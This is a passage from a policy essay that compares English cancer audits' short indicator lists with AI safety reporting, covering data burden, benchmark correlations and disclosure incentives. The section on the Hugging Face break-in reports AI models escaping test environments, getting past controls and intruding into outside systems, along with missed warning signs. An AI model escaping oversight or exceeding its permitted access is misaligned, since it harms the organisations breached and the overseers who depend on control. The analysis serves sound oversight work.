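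Hospitals have little choice about taking part in national audits. The bowel cancer audit has been mandatory since 2010, according to ACPGBI's *National Bowel Cancer Audit*. NHS providers must also publish a yearly account of the quality of their services, and NHS England lists the audits it advises them to prioritise and include in that account, according to HQIP's *Latest news* (2026).

Suppose a woman in Leeds has bowel cancer. Her hospital records the diagnosis, its stage and her treatment in its own system, then sends these records to the National Disease Registration Service, part of NHS England, which collates and checks them for the whole country. NATCAN's analysts link them to other national datasets, such as hospital admissions and chemotherapy, and calculate each indicator for each hospital. For six of the ten bowel cancer indicators, they also adjust for differences between patients,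 so that a hospital doesn't look worse just because it operates on older or sicker people.

The results appear in a yearly report and on dashboards that the team updates every quarter. *National Bowel Cancer Audit State of the Nation Report* (Braun, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2025) covers 37,730 people diagnosed in 2023. Of those who had major surgery, 2.5 percent died within 90 days, down from 3.1 percent in 2019. Overall, 33 percent of rectal cancer patients had radiotherapy before surgery, but the share ranged from 6 percent at one hospital to 87 percent at another, a range that no hospital could have discovered from its own records.

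If a hospital's result is much worse than chance would explain, the audit team rechecks the data and works with the hospital to find the reason. The hospital's response usually becomes public. NHS England's *Clinical audits and registries* explains that HQIP's procedure also flags hospitals that fail to take part, so they can't avoid scrutiny by staying silent.

All this takes time, so the report on patients from 2023 came out in October 2025, about 21 months after the year ended. The dashboards are quicker because they use a version of the registration data that is available sooner but less complete. Such a system is good for comparing hospitals and learning from the differences, but it is much too slow to give a warning.

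### HQIP's rules on burden

HQIP (2024) requires the teams that run its audits to limit the work they cause hospitals. It counts the time, effort and cost of collecting and submitting data as burden, but not the work of acting on the results. Its main rules are:

- The team must identify every data field it requests in its analysis plan as necessary for at least one published report or dashboard.
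- The field must be part of normal good record keeping for the care in question.
- The team must use existing electronic data where they are available, and must justify any special collection to HQIP and the funder.
- Each metric must correspond to an evidence-based standard or allow a comparison of outcomes.
- The team must review its metrics and datasets every year, and retire those that no longer serve the audit's aims or where patients' outcomes have shown a sustained improvement.

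The first rule requires a team to decide what it will publish before it decides what to request. This excludes fields added only because they might be interesting one day, which make many forms long. The second rule excludes fields that would be useful to the analyst but that no doctor would record while treating the patient.

None of these rules sets a number, and neither does a companion statement in which HQIP (2024) says it works with audits to "limit metrics". The approval process limits additions, because HQIP and the funder must both agree before a team can add a metric or dataset. The funders have also set HQIP performance targets for reducing burden and using existing data, which give HQIP its own reason to refuse additions. A legislature faces no such check when it adds an item to a reporting law.

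A literal reading of the rule on retirement would allow the team to retire the death rate after bowel cancer surgery, which has fallen and is well below the audit's target of 6 percent. The 2025 report still includes the rate, which seems right because a hospital can get worse again after it has improved.

Retiring an indicator is at least easy to reverse when the data come from routine records, because analysts can keep calculating it privately and reinstate it if the figures deteriorate. But when a regulator removes a question from a form, the data stop, and nobody will see a later decline.

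### From more than 20 candidates to eight

NATCAN began work in October 2022 with six new audits and took over four existing ones the following year. According to *Quality Improvement Goals and Performance Indicators* (Walker, 2024), each team first decided which patients and stages of care to cover and chose five improvement goals. It then aimed to define ten indicators of progress towards them. The annual reports may contain fewer, because the team publishes an indicator only when the data are available and the statistical method is ready.

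The *National Prostate Cancer Audit Quality Improvement Plan* (Tree, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team used three tests to cut a list of more than 20 candidate measures to eight.

An indicator must be *measurable*, meaning that the available data allow a valid, reliable and fair definition and that the team can attribute the result to a particular hospital or unit. Emergency readmission within 90 days of prostate surgery meets this requirement because admission records show which patients were readmitted and where they had their surgery.

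A measure must also be *actionable*, meaning that the people who receive the result should understand what causes good and bad performance and be able to change it. A hospital that operates on too many men with low-risk cancer can offer more of them monitoring instead, but it can do much less about the age of the men in its area.

Finally, an indicator must be *improvable*, meaning that results are either poor in general or vary between hospitals without good reason. An indicator on which every hospital scores 99 percent would fail, however important the care it describes. The problem should also affect many patients, and trying to solve it shouldn't cause new harm.

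The eight remaining indicators cover late diagnosis (one), probable overtreatment (one), possible undertreatment (two) and complications (four). Some of them balance each other. A hospital could improve its undertreatment score by operating on everybody, but its overtreatment score would then get worse. A designer who cuts a list one item at a time could easily remove one indicator from such a pair, and the other would then reward the wrong behaviour.

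The team can't apply the tests perfectly in advance because, as Tree and colleagues acknowledge, it is often hard to know how much hospitals differ, or why, before measuring them. They expect the indicators to change as they learn from the audit, and they review the plan every year. The same three tests guide the other cancer audits, according to HQIP's *National Bowel Cancer Audit*.

Scotland's health boards must report on slightly more indicators, about 10 to 15 for each type of tumour, according to Public Health Scotland's 2020 page *Cancer Quality Performance Indicators (QPI)*. The range seems to have been chosen because a committee could agree on round numbers, and there is no sign that anyone tested it against seven or twenty. Still, two health services with similar patients chose lists of similar length, which suggests that a list of about this length is workable.

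### Ten indicators from eleven datasets

The limit of ten applies to what NATCAN compares and publishes, not to the data its analysts hold. NATCAN's *Understanding Practice in the National Clinical Audit and Patient Outcomes Programme (UPCARE)* (2026) gives the number of items collected for the bowel cancer audit as zero, and names eleven existing datasets that the audit draws on, including records of admissions, radiotherapy, scans, waiting times and emergency care.

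A single indicator can require nine data fields. To calculate the percentage of patients who die within 90 days of surgery, an analyst needs the date of the operation and the date of any death. To adjust the result fairly, she also needs each patient's age, sex, general fitness before the operation and cancer site, plus three separate codes for how far the cancer had spread.

The bowel cancer audit's move to routine records in 2024, rather than its limit of ten indicators, ended the need for hospitals to submit data separately. An eleventh indicator that used the same records would require no more data entry from hospitals, but analysts would need time to develop it, and hospital managers would have one more result to understand and act on. The limit therefore probably benefits mainly the people who have to use the comparison.

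The cancer audits are an extreme case in this respect. NHS England notes that many audits and registries still rely on data that hospitals collect specially for them. For those audits and registries, a longer list means more work.

Routine data also have gaps. One bowel cancer indicator is the share of patients who saw a specialist nurse, with a target of more than 95 percent. The result in England was 93 percent, but that covered only the 69 percent of patients whose records had an entry for this item. The true figure could be anywhere from 64 percent, if none of the other patients saw a nurse, to 95 percent, if all of them did. The published 93 percent is right only if patients with no entry saw a nurse at about the same rate as the rest.

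Data on genetic testing of tumours were worse. Braun and colleagues had to leave out 75 of the 119 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals in England, because their data were incomplete. They found the gaps by looking at patients who had received drugs that doctors may give only after a genetic test. If such a patient had no test on record, the test must have been done but never reached the national data. The analysts kept a trust only if more than 70 percent of its patients on these drugs had a recorded test.

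Gaps in the data can have trivial causes that a shorter list of indicators would not fix. NPCA (2026), the prostate cancer audit's newsletter, reports that small faults in how a hospital has configured its software can lead to major gaps or errors in national data on drug treatment.

### Checking a sample

An analyst can find some errors by comparing datasets, but somebody has to check the original record to find out whether an entry is true. In registries in the United States, an auditor commonly picks some of the patients a hospital has reported, or some of the fields on each form, and compares those entries with the medical notes.

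How much an auditor learns depends mainly on how many records she checks. The number the hospital sent hardly matters unless she checks a large share of them. If 10 percent of records contain an error, a random sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 percent do, the chance falls to 26 percent. Thirty records also give only a rough estimate of the error rate. When the true rate is 10 percent, her estimate will typically be off by about five percentage points, compared with less than two if she checks 300 records.

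Sampling makes a longer list less work to verify. If a form has 50 fields and the auditor checks ten of them at random, she does about a fifth of the reading. A hospital that doesn't know which ten she will choose has a reason to be careful with all 50. She will still miss patients whom the hospital never reported.

### What AI developers lack by comparison

HQIP's rules assume that good records already exist and that hospitals keep them in much the same way. AI developers have plenty of records, but each company logs its tests and its models' behaviour in its own systems, and no national body collects the records in a common format. A regulator who told developers to report from existing data would avoid some extra work, but would receive several kinds of data that are hard to combine.

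AI developers also lack common definitions and still set their own capability thresholds. The bowel cancer audit, by contrast, covers adults whose diagnosis has one of three international codes, so it counts patients in Cardiff and Leeds in the same way.

Getting enough similar cases is a harder problem, because legislation can't supply them. NATCAN publishes a hospital's result on an indicator only if it is based on at least ten patients, and even ten is few for a rare outcome. Suppose 2.5 percent of patients die after an operation. A hospital that does 100 operations has about an 8 percent chance of seeing no deaths, and one that does 20 has a 60 percent chance. Having no deaths at the smaller hospital is therefore almost no evidence of its surgeons' skill. A developer that releases three models a year would need more than three years to reach ten releases, and by then the early models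 would have little in common with the late ones.

NHS England's guide says that looking for outliers works best when one organisation is responsible for a distinct procedure that leads to a specific outcome. This describes surgery well, but not the release of a model that millions of people then use for different purposes.

A developer can partly make up for the shortage of cases by running the same safety test thousands of times on one model, which would give a precise failure rate for that test. But a regulator could compare two companies' rates only if both ran the same test under the same conditions.

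NATCAN's analysts calculate hospitals' indicators, while AI developers currently summarise their own results. A hospital therefore can't simply claim a perfect score, as some Dutch hospitals did when they calculated their own indicators. It could still enter false data, but it would have to do so patient by patient. An AI regulator's one advantage over NATCAN is having few enough reports to read them all.

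### How firm the limit is

The limit of ten is less strict than it sounds. Walker's September 2024 table for the bowel cancer audit has 18 rows. The team had marked five of them for introduction once it had developed the methods, and two as "contextualising" measures, which give background to the results, leaving eleven. The 2025 report contains ten performance indicators and three contextual measures, 13 in all.

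In 2024, genetic testing of advanced tumours was a future indicator with a target of 80 percent. A year later it was a contextual measure with a target of 70 percent, for patients under 75. Hospitals still see a figure and a target, but under the new label the measure no longer counts towards the ten.

Another way to stay within a limit is to put several figures into one indicator. The kidney cancer audit has ten rows, one of which contains two waiting times. The metastatic breast cancer audit also has ten, but one of them is the share of patients who survive one, three or five years, so reporting all ten takes twelve percentages. All of these have good clinical reasons, and the teams were not necessarily trying to get round the rule. But a legislator who limits a list to ten measures without defining a measure should expect some of them to contain several figures.

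Short lists can also add up to a long one for the manager responsible for a whole hospital, even if each is short for the specialist who uses it. Ten audits with ten indicators each make 100 indicators, and a large hospital may treat all ten cancers. In Scotland, the page from 2020 shows national reports for 14 groups of cancers, which would make 140 to 210 indicators at 10 to 15 per group.

The problem is worse when several organisations each keep a list of their own. In 2017 the Health Foundation, a British charity, mapped the national indicators for three areas of care:

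| Area of care | Indicators | Sources | Published for each trust | Published for each ward or team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 68 | 23 | 32 | 10 |
| Children's and young people's mental health | 56 | 15 | 13 | 1 |
| Kidney disease | 47 | 16 | 24 | 10 |

The 23 sources for breast cancer, such as audits and patient surveys, average about three indicators each. Even if every source had kept to a limit of ten, the total could still have been far too high. Eleven organisations collected or used the data, and the researchers struggled to establish which national body was looking at what, or why. They could not identify anyone who kept an overview.

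The study also included interviews with 52 clinicians and managers in five teams. Most of those working on breast cancer and kidney disease considered the indicators relevant or meaningful, but the teams made little use of any except those from one dialysis audit. Many collected their own data instead. This may be partly because a team can't do much with a national average, and only 10 of the 68 breast cancer indicators were available for individual wards or teams.

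The count predates NATCAN, and the total for breast cancer may be quite different now. NATCAN has since added two breast cancer audits, while HQIP has committed to working with the funders to find and reduce duplicate data requests. AI developers already face a small version of this problem because California, New York and Illinois each keep their own list and no one is responsible for the total.

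### Whether shorter lists have helped

Several health policy institutes have recommended that hospitals monitor fewer indicators, but hospitals don't always choose carefully which ones to keep. Heenan, Randall and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple case study of processes used by hospitals to select performance indicators*, interviewed 13 executives at four large hospitals in Ontario. None of the hospitals used a formal consensus method or voted on the list, and none involved unit managers in the choice. The executives also struggled to reconcile the indicators that the government required with those that would help them run their hospitals.

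Intensive care units in the Netherlands shortened their list more systematically, and researchers then tested the shorter list. *Putting measurement on a diet* (Zegers, Verhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than half of the quality data that doctors and nurses there recorded was mainly for accountability to others. Zegers and colleagues started with 122 indicators and removed duplicates and obviously irrelevant ones, which left 69. They then asked a panel of 34 intensive care doctors, nurses, and former patients or their relatives to rate each one from 1 to 9 for its usefulness in improving care.

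The ratings eliminated 41 indicators. The panel clearly accepted 12, disagreed about 16, and proposed 10 more. After group discussions, the researchers arrived at 17. Some of the reduction came from merging indicators. For example, five about incidents and how staff discussed them became one about whether the unit learned from serious incidents, and six about survivors' health also became one.

The panel rejected indicators for reasons similar to the prostate audit's tests. Managers had never used some of the indicators. Others measured events too rare to guide improvement, such as infections from intravenous lines, and others recorded routine care, which made clinicians feel that their supervisors distrusted them. Zegers and colleagues had deliberately kept managers and inspectors off the panel, so the list reflects what clinicians and patients find useful. An inspector might well have kept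 some of the indicators the panel rejected.

From May 2021 to June 2023, seven hospitals told their intensive care staff to record data only for a core set of indicators, of which there were 16 according to Zegers (2022). Hesselink, Verhage and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing administrative burden by implementing a core set of quality indicators*, found that the median time spent on documentation fell by half, a saving of 30 minutes a day. Staff also reported fewer unnecessary tasks, though almost a third still had some, and they did not enjoy their work more than before. Neither the death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, nor the rate of readmission to intensive care changed significantly.

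This is the most direct evidence available on what happens when organisations shorten a list. It suggests that a shorter list saves time, but the staff estimated their own hours, and the response rate fell from 60 to 40 percent over the study. If the busiest people stopped answering, the saving would look larger than it was. The evidence that the change did no harm is weaker. With only seven units, a small rise in deaths could have gone undetected, and the outcomes measured would not have shown problems that the discarded indicators were meant to detect.

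The study also doesn't show whether people report more accurately when they have less to report. Hesselink and colleagues measured time, burden, job satisfaction, deaths and readmissions, but not the quality of the remaining data. The English cancer audits don't show this either, because the bowel cancer audit changed its data source soon after it joined NATCAN, which could explain any improvement. There seems to be no study in which similar hospitals reported on lists of different lengths and someone checked their answers against patients' records.

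## What a short list leaves out

An official who drops an item from a reporting list loses the information it would have provided. Two studies of surgery found that this loss can be close to nothing, which is fair evidence for short lists, although the studies addressed a narrower question than the one AI regulators face.

### Six variables for heart surgery

A registry may adjust a hospital's death rate for the condition of its patients, but each characteristic it uses, such as age, adds a field to the form. In *Assessing the Outcomes of Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft-Surgery*, Tu, Sykora and Naylor (1997) asked how many of these fields a fair comparison needs. An expert panel had sorted 44 characteristics by importance, with seven in a core group and 13 in the next. Using the records of all 5,517 patients who had a bypass operation on its own in Ontario in 1993, Tu and colleagues built 12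 increasingly detailed statistical models from six of the core characteristics and six from the next group.

The researchers compared the models by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The area was 0.77 with the six core characteristics and 0.79 with all twelve, a difference that could be due to chance. The adjusted death rates of the province's nine heart surgery hospitals, and their order, also stabilized once the model included the first six.

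Dimick, Osborne and colleagues (2010), in *Risk adjustment for comparing hospital quality with surgery*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 74,887 patients who had one of five common operations at 184 American hospitals. They compared models with 21, 12 and 5 variables. The area under the curve differed by only 0.02 between the longest and shortest models, for both deaths and complications. They also checked whether the choice of model changed hospitals' results. For deaths, the correlation between hospitals' results from the 21- and 5-variable models was 0.94 to 0.99, depending on the operation, where 1 means the two sets of results rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. A few hospitals will still change places at 0.94, which matters if the lowest ones face a penalty, but for most purposes the other 16 variables added very little.

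Both studies reduced the number of data fields behind a measure without reducing the number of measures. They show how few facts about patients an analyst needs to compare hospitals on one outcome, such as death, but not how few outcomes are enough to compare. A hospital where few patients die may still leave many with infections, and no model of the death rate would reveal that, whether it used five variables or 21.

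Tu and colleagues could tell that six characteristics were enough because they knew which of the 5,517 patients had died. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so regulators can't test questions in the same way to find the best six.

### How much another measure adds

When several measures reflect the same underlying quality, a formula can show how much each additional one adds. Suppose each measure of a hospital reflects partly how well the hospital is run and partly chance and the measure's own peculiarities. Averaging the measures keeps the shared part, while the rest tends to cancel out.

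Let each measure have a variance of 1, of which a share *r* comes from the shared quality. Then *r* is also the correlation between any two of the measures. In an average of *k* measures, the shared quality still contributes *r*, but the peculiarities contribute only (1 − *r*)/*k*. The reliability of the average is the share of its variance that comes from the shared quality:

*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

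| Measures averaged | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

If the correlation between measures is 0.5, a list of ten has a reliability of 0.91, and doubling it to 20 adds only 0.04. If the correlation is 0.1, a list of ten has a reliability of 0.53, and reaching 0.91 takes 90 measures.

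In surgery, for example, *Composite quality measures of abdominal surgery at a population level* describes a score that estimates a hospital's true complication rate for one operation partly from its complication rates for others. Including the other operations made hospital assessments more reliable. The proposed explanation is that the same structures and ways of working lead to better results in all of them.

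The formula holds only for measures of one shared quality. A low correlation may mean that the measures are poor, or that they are good measures of separate things, in which case averaging them is a mistake. Suppose a model never helps with weapons or breaks into computers, but deceives its developer. It passes two tests out of three, and an official who sees only the average will not know which danger the model poses.

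When the dangers are separate, whoever writes the list needs to know how well a measure that is kept would predict one that is dropped. If two measures correlate at *r*, one accounts for *r*² of the variation in the other. That is 88 percent at a correlation of 0.94, 25 percent at 0.5, and 1 percent at 0.1. So a low correlation is a reason for a longer list, whether the measures are noisy or the dangers are separate.

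### Capability scores mostly move together

AI models' scores on different capability tests overlap a great deal. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 language models on ten well-known benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. It found that one underlying ability was enough to account for the scores, explaining 75 percent of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single dimension accounted for 79.4 percent of the variance in the scores of recent frontier models.

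*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found an even higher share, 90 percent, using only five benchmarks and 19 models. But in the same data, scores on a coding test had a correlation of just 0.04 with scores on a test of hard general knowledge, which was not one of the five benchmarks. An official who kept only one of those two tests would have learned almost nothing about how models scored on the other.

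Still, if she wanted to know only how capable a model is in general, she would need very few tests. If a shared factor explains 75 percent of the variance in test scores, the typical correlation between two tests is about 0.75, and three tests together give a reliability of 0.9.

### Safety scores often don't

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. The capability benchmarks ranked the models in much the same order, even when one was described as a test of reasoning and another as a test of knowledge. But safety benchmarks for the same thing often produced different rankings. Many correlations among the tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and among the tests of bias, were close to zero or negative.

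They also tried to predict models' answers to individual questions, first assuming that two benchmarks measured one ability and then that they measured two. Assuming two abilities raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.012 for benchmarks of the same capability and by 0.032 for benchmarks of the same safety concept. Both gains are small, so this evidence is less striking than the rankings, but it supports the same conclusion. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, since a concept such as bias may have several parts.

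Benchmarks graded by a language model resembled each other more than benchmarks on the same subject did. If a regulator chose ten safety measures that all relied on this kind of grading, all ten could end up measuring the grader's tendencies.

A short list can also include a topic without measuring it well. The accuracy score on BBQ, one of the bias benchmarks, ranks models more like the reasoning tests do than like the other bias tests do. BBQ gives the model a vague story about two people and asks, for instance, which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model will get this wrong, but so will one that reasons badly. According to Desai and colleagues, this score is often the only result on bias that companies report when they release a model. If it were the only bias measure on a list of ten, the list would appear to cover bias but would largely fail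 to measure it.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to count the separate parts of safety. They tested 192 models on eight benchmarks and analysed the overlap using the 134 models with complete scores. A single factor explained 47 percent of the variance, far less than in the capability studies. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 percent. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, so a measure of one can't substitute for a measure of the other.

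Some of the eight benchmarks were nearly duplicates. Two tests of refusing harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89, and a regulator could drop either without losing much. Both correlated at around −0.7 with a test that rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the first two and fail the third, so the two kinds of test should be reported together, just as the prostate cancer audit counts both overtreatment and undertreatment.

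Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also shortened the tests. With 25 well-chosen questions for each of the three factors, less than 2 percent of the full set, they could recover a model's standing on all three. This is close to what the surgical studies found. Each measure can rest on much less data than people usually collect for it, but all three measures are still needed.

The disagreement is at least as great for agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three tests of agent safety. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was the safest on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. On R-Judge, which asks a model to pick out unsafe behaviour in records of what other agents did, it recognised only 4 percent of the harmless records as harmless, the lowest share of any model. The median correlation among five scores, apparently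 including two from tests of general knowledge, was 0.22. Ten such scores combined would have a reliability of 0.74 if they all reflected one shared quality, but there may be no such quality, because the benchmarks test different skills.

Across their first seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm scores and the share of harmless R-Judge records that models recognised as harmless, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A regulator that oversees only a few companies and has results from seven models therefore can't safely drop a measure just because it seems to duplicate another.

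Some evidence weighs against separate measures. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examined a single test of refusal, MultiJail, and found that models' refusals of very different harms followed one main pattern, about seven times as strong as the next. One good measure of refusal may therefore cover many harmful subjects, but it would not cover truthfulness or what an agent does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful.

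None of these tests closely matches the catastrophic risks that the state laws define, so applying the results to those risks takes some guesswork. Desai and colleagues found that more capable models tended to do worse on their group of tests for unsafe behaviour, which includes one on knowledge useful for making weapons. An official could probably learn a good deal about what a model is *able* to do from a few capability measures. She would probably need separate measures for what it tends to do and for whether the company's safeguards work.

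### How a fixed list ages

Even a well-chosen measure may not stay useful for long. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI released in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best models. If New York's legislators had written this test into their law in 2025, the test would have stopped being informative before the law took effect.

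The two scores aren't strictly comparable either. Epoch had found errors in many of the problems, and the later score is for a corrected set of 43 instead of the original 50. A regulator who fixes a faulty measure may no longer be able to compare new answers with old ones.

METR's measure of how long a task AI models can handle has a different problem. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. An official who required this number would now get "at least 16 hours" for the strongest models, and couldn't tell whether the next model was slightly better or twice as good.

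Safety tests also become saturated. Desai and colleagues set aside four of their 56 benchmarks, two of them safety tests, because the best model scored barely higher than the median one. They had stopped collecting data early for four others for the same reason. A saturated safety test may do more harm on a list than a saturated capability test, because every company scores well on it and the scores look reassuring.

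Registries review their measures every year to keep them from going out of date. A legislature that names a test in a statute has to amend the statute to change the test. It could instead name only the danger and let an agency choose the test, but each time the agency changed the test, new results would no longer be comparable with earlier ones.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A new kind of event tests a list harder than an old benchmark does. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model used only internally. The models were running with reduced safeguards,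 and their actions conflicted with the goals of their assigned tasks.

The behaviour that led to the Hugging Face intrusion had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI therefore had something to report in May and June, but would any existing duty have required it to tell an official?

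The report due at a model's release would not have shown an official that the controls were failing, because OpenAI had not released the main model. The published framework covers internal use, but only as a plan, so it would not have shown the failure either.

Incident-reporting duties probably wouldn't have helped in time either. California's was the only one in force, and until there is harm it covers only a model's deception of its developer. A model that escapes a test environment may have got around a control without deceiving anyone, so whether the duty covers such a case is debatable. Europe's Code of Practice has a broader category for serious cybersecurity breaches, but it requires a report only after a breach has happened.

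The quarterly summary of risk assessments for internal use had the best chance of revealing the escapes, since it covers models that the public never sees. A summary for April to June might have reached California at about the time of the attack. But it only has to cover assessments that the company made, and staff who had overlooked the escapes would not have written them up. The federal proposal of 2024 had a similar weakness. Companies would have been asked every quarter for any other information relevant to safety, but OpenAI would have included the escapes only if somebody there had thought they mattered.

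Benchmark scores would have given a vague warning at most. A test of hacking ability could show that the models were capable of such an attack, and OpenAI was running these tests when the attack happened. A test of whether the models refuse harmful requests would have been irrelevant, because nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

Two measures that none of these laws requires might have worked better. One is the number of times each quarter that a model reached a system it had no permission to use. To report that number, OpenAI would have had to look for such cases, and it might have noticed the pattern in May. The other is the percentage of internal agent activity that a company monitors as closely as its public products. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the safeguards it uses in production would have identified the incident as unsafe. If that is right,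 the company already had safeguards that could catch its agents but wasn't using them where the agents were running. An official who saw the percentage could have spotted that gap before the incident.

These measures are easy to think of now, but someone writing a list of ten in 2025 might well have filled it with questions about weapons, refusals and the theft of model weights. Even a specialist who helped to investigate the attack titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A list can only cover dangers that somebody has thought of, and doubling its length would not have guaranteed that it included either of these questions.

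### Leaving the unforeseen to incident reports

Defenders of short lists can reasonably reply that surprises belong in incident reports and open-ended questions rather than in a fixed list, because there a company can describe something that no one has yet defined a measure for.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants these investigations to establish: which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. METR also wants investigators to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, if possible, and to assess whether the developer's planned remedies would work. Hardly any of this would fit into a measure that every company reports each quarter, and most of it would be meaningless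 for a company that had no incident.

The answers also take time. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could supply basic facts sooner. OpenAI (2026) published a first statement on 21 July, added to it on 29 July and linked it to its full findings on 26 August, 36 days after the first statement. If a fixed form had been due on the first day, OpenAI would have had to leave most of it blank.

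But someone has to notice an incident and recognise it as one before it can be reported. In May and June OpenAI had events that belonged in the answer to an open-ended question, but the people who could have reported them either missed them or didn't act on them. Hospital staff overlook harm to patients for much the same reason. A few fixed measures can help if they show how hard a company looks for incidents. A report of no incidents means more from a company that monitors nearly all its agents than from one that monitors a tenth of them.

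The company may also decide how much an open-ended report covers. OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to investigate the attack independently, and they produced 91 pages on it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, although the company itself said the behaviour had begun in May.

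## How competition changes what companies report

A company that limits an inquiry into its own failures to one week may have practical reasons, but it also has competitors to consider. English hospitals risk less by sharing their results with each other. A hospital in Leeds loses few patients if one in Plymouth learns its death rate, and the surgeons who run the national audits belong to the same colleges as the surgeons they compare. An AI developer that publishes its failures can lose customers to a rival that has published none, and explaining how it trains and tests its models may help the rival catch up. It therefore has reasons to report less than it knows, delay its reports, or calculate its results in the most flattering way.

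### Why silence should fail, and why it survives

Economists who studied disclosure in the early 1980s started from an argument that companies can't hide poor results by staying silent. Suppose every company has run the same safety test, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Publishing is free, nobody can lie, and customers value each company's product at the score they believe it got. If no company publishes, customers assume each scored the average, 50. A company that scored 80 would be undervalued by 30 points, so it publishes, and so does every other company above 50. Customers then know that the silent companies are all in the lower half, and assume they scored 25. Every company above 25 then publishes, the assumption falls to 12.5, and so on until only the company with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing.

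Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) described this process, called *unravelling*. If it always happened, customers would treat every blank as the worst possible answer, and nobody would need a reporting law.

Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, dropped the assumption that publishing is free. A company suffers what he called a proprietary cost when rivals learn something from its disclosure. Suppose that cost is equivalent to 20 points of the company's score. The company now publishes only if its score minus 20 is higher than the score customers assume for silent companies, which in this example puts the threshold at 40. Companies below 40 stay silent, customers assume they scored 20 on average, and a company with exactly 40 ends up with 20 whether or not it publishes. Silence is still a bad sign, but a silent company's score could be anywhere from very poor to slightly below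 average.

The same model can explain why companies report late. Zhu, in lecture slides on Verrecchia's paper, notes that the proprietary cost may shrink over time, which lowers the threshold. If the cost in the example falls from 20 to 10, the threshold falls from 40 to 20, and a company that scored 30 publishes its score. An AI developer might similarly describe a training method once its rivals have discovered it themselves.

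Companies also withhold information that rivals couldn't use. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained that they can do this because outsiders don't know whether the company has the information at all. Suppose again that publishing is free, but that one company in nine never ran the test and can't prove that it didn't. Customers can only assume that this company would have scored 50. Two of the other eight have scores below 25, with an average of 12.5. If all three keep quiet, customers can't tell them apart and assume that each would score the average of 50, 12.5 and 12.5, which is 25. The two with bad results therefore do better by keeping quiet than by publishing their scores.

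If a law required every company to run the test, a company could no longer hide a result by keeping quiet about having run it. This is still possible in California, New York and Illinois for internal use of models, because a developer must summarise any assessment it made, but an official can't easily tell whether it made one.

Something like unravelling may have happened in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, other admissions of misbehaving models followed, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that its Claude models had got out of test environments and into the systems of real organisations. Outsiders had little reason before July to think that a developer had looked for such cases, but afterwards a developer that said nothing could expect to be asked whether it had. But Anthropic may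 simply have checked its own records after reading about OpenAI's case, and unravelling would not be needed to explain that.

Companies that must report a short list of safety measures would not necessarily stop volunteering other information. In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) model both a cost of disclosure and doubt about what the manager knows, and find that public information can lead managers to disclose more voluntarily. Their model is about share prices, so it can only suggest that the same might be true of safety.

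### Effort follows the measures

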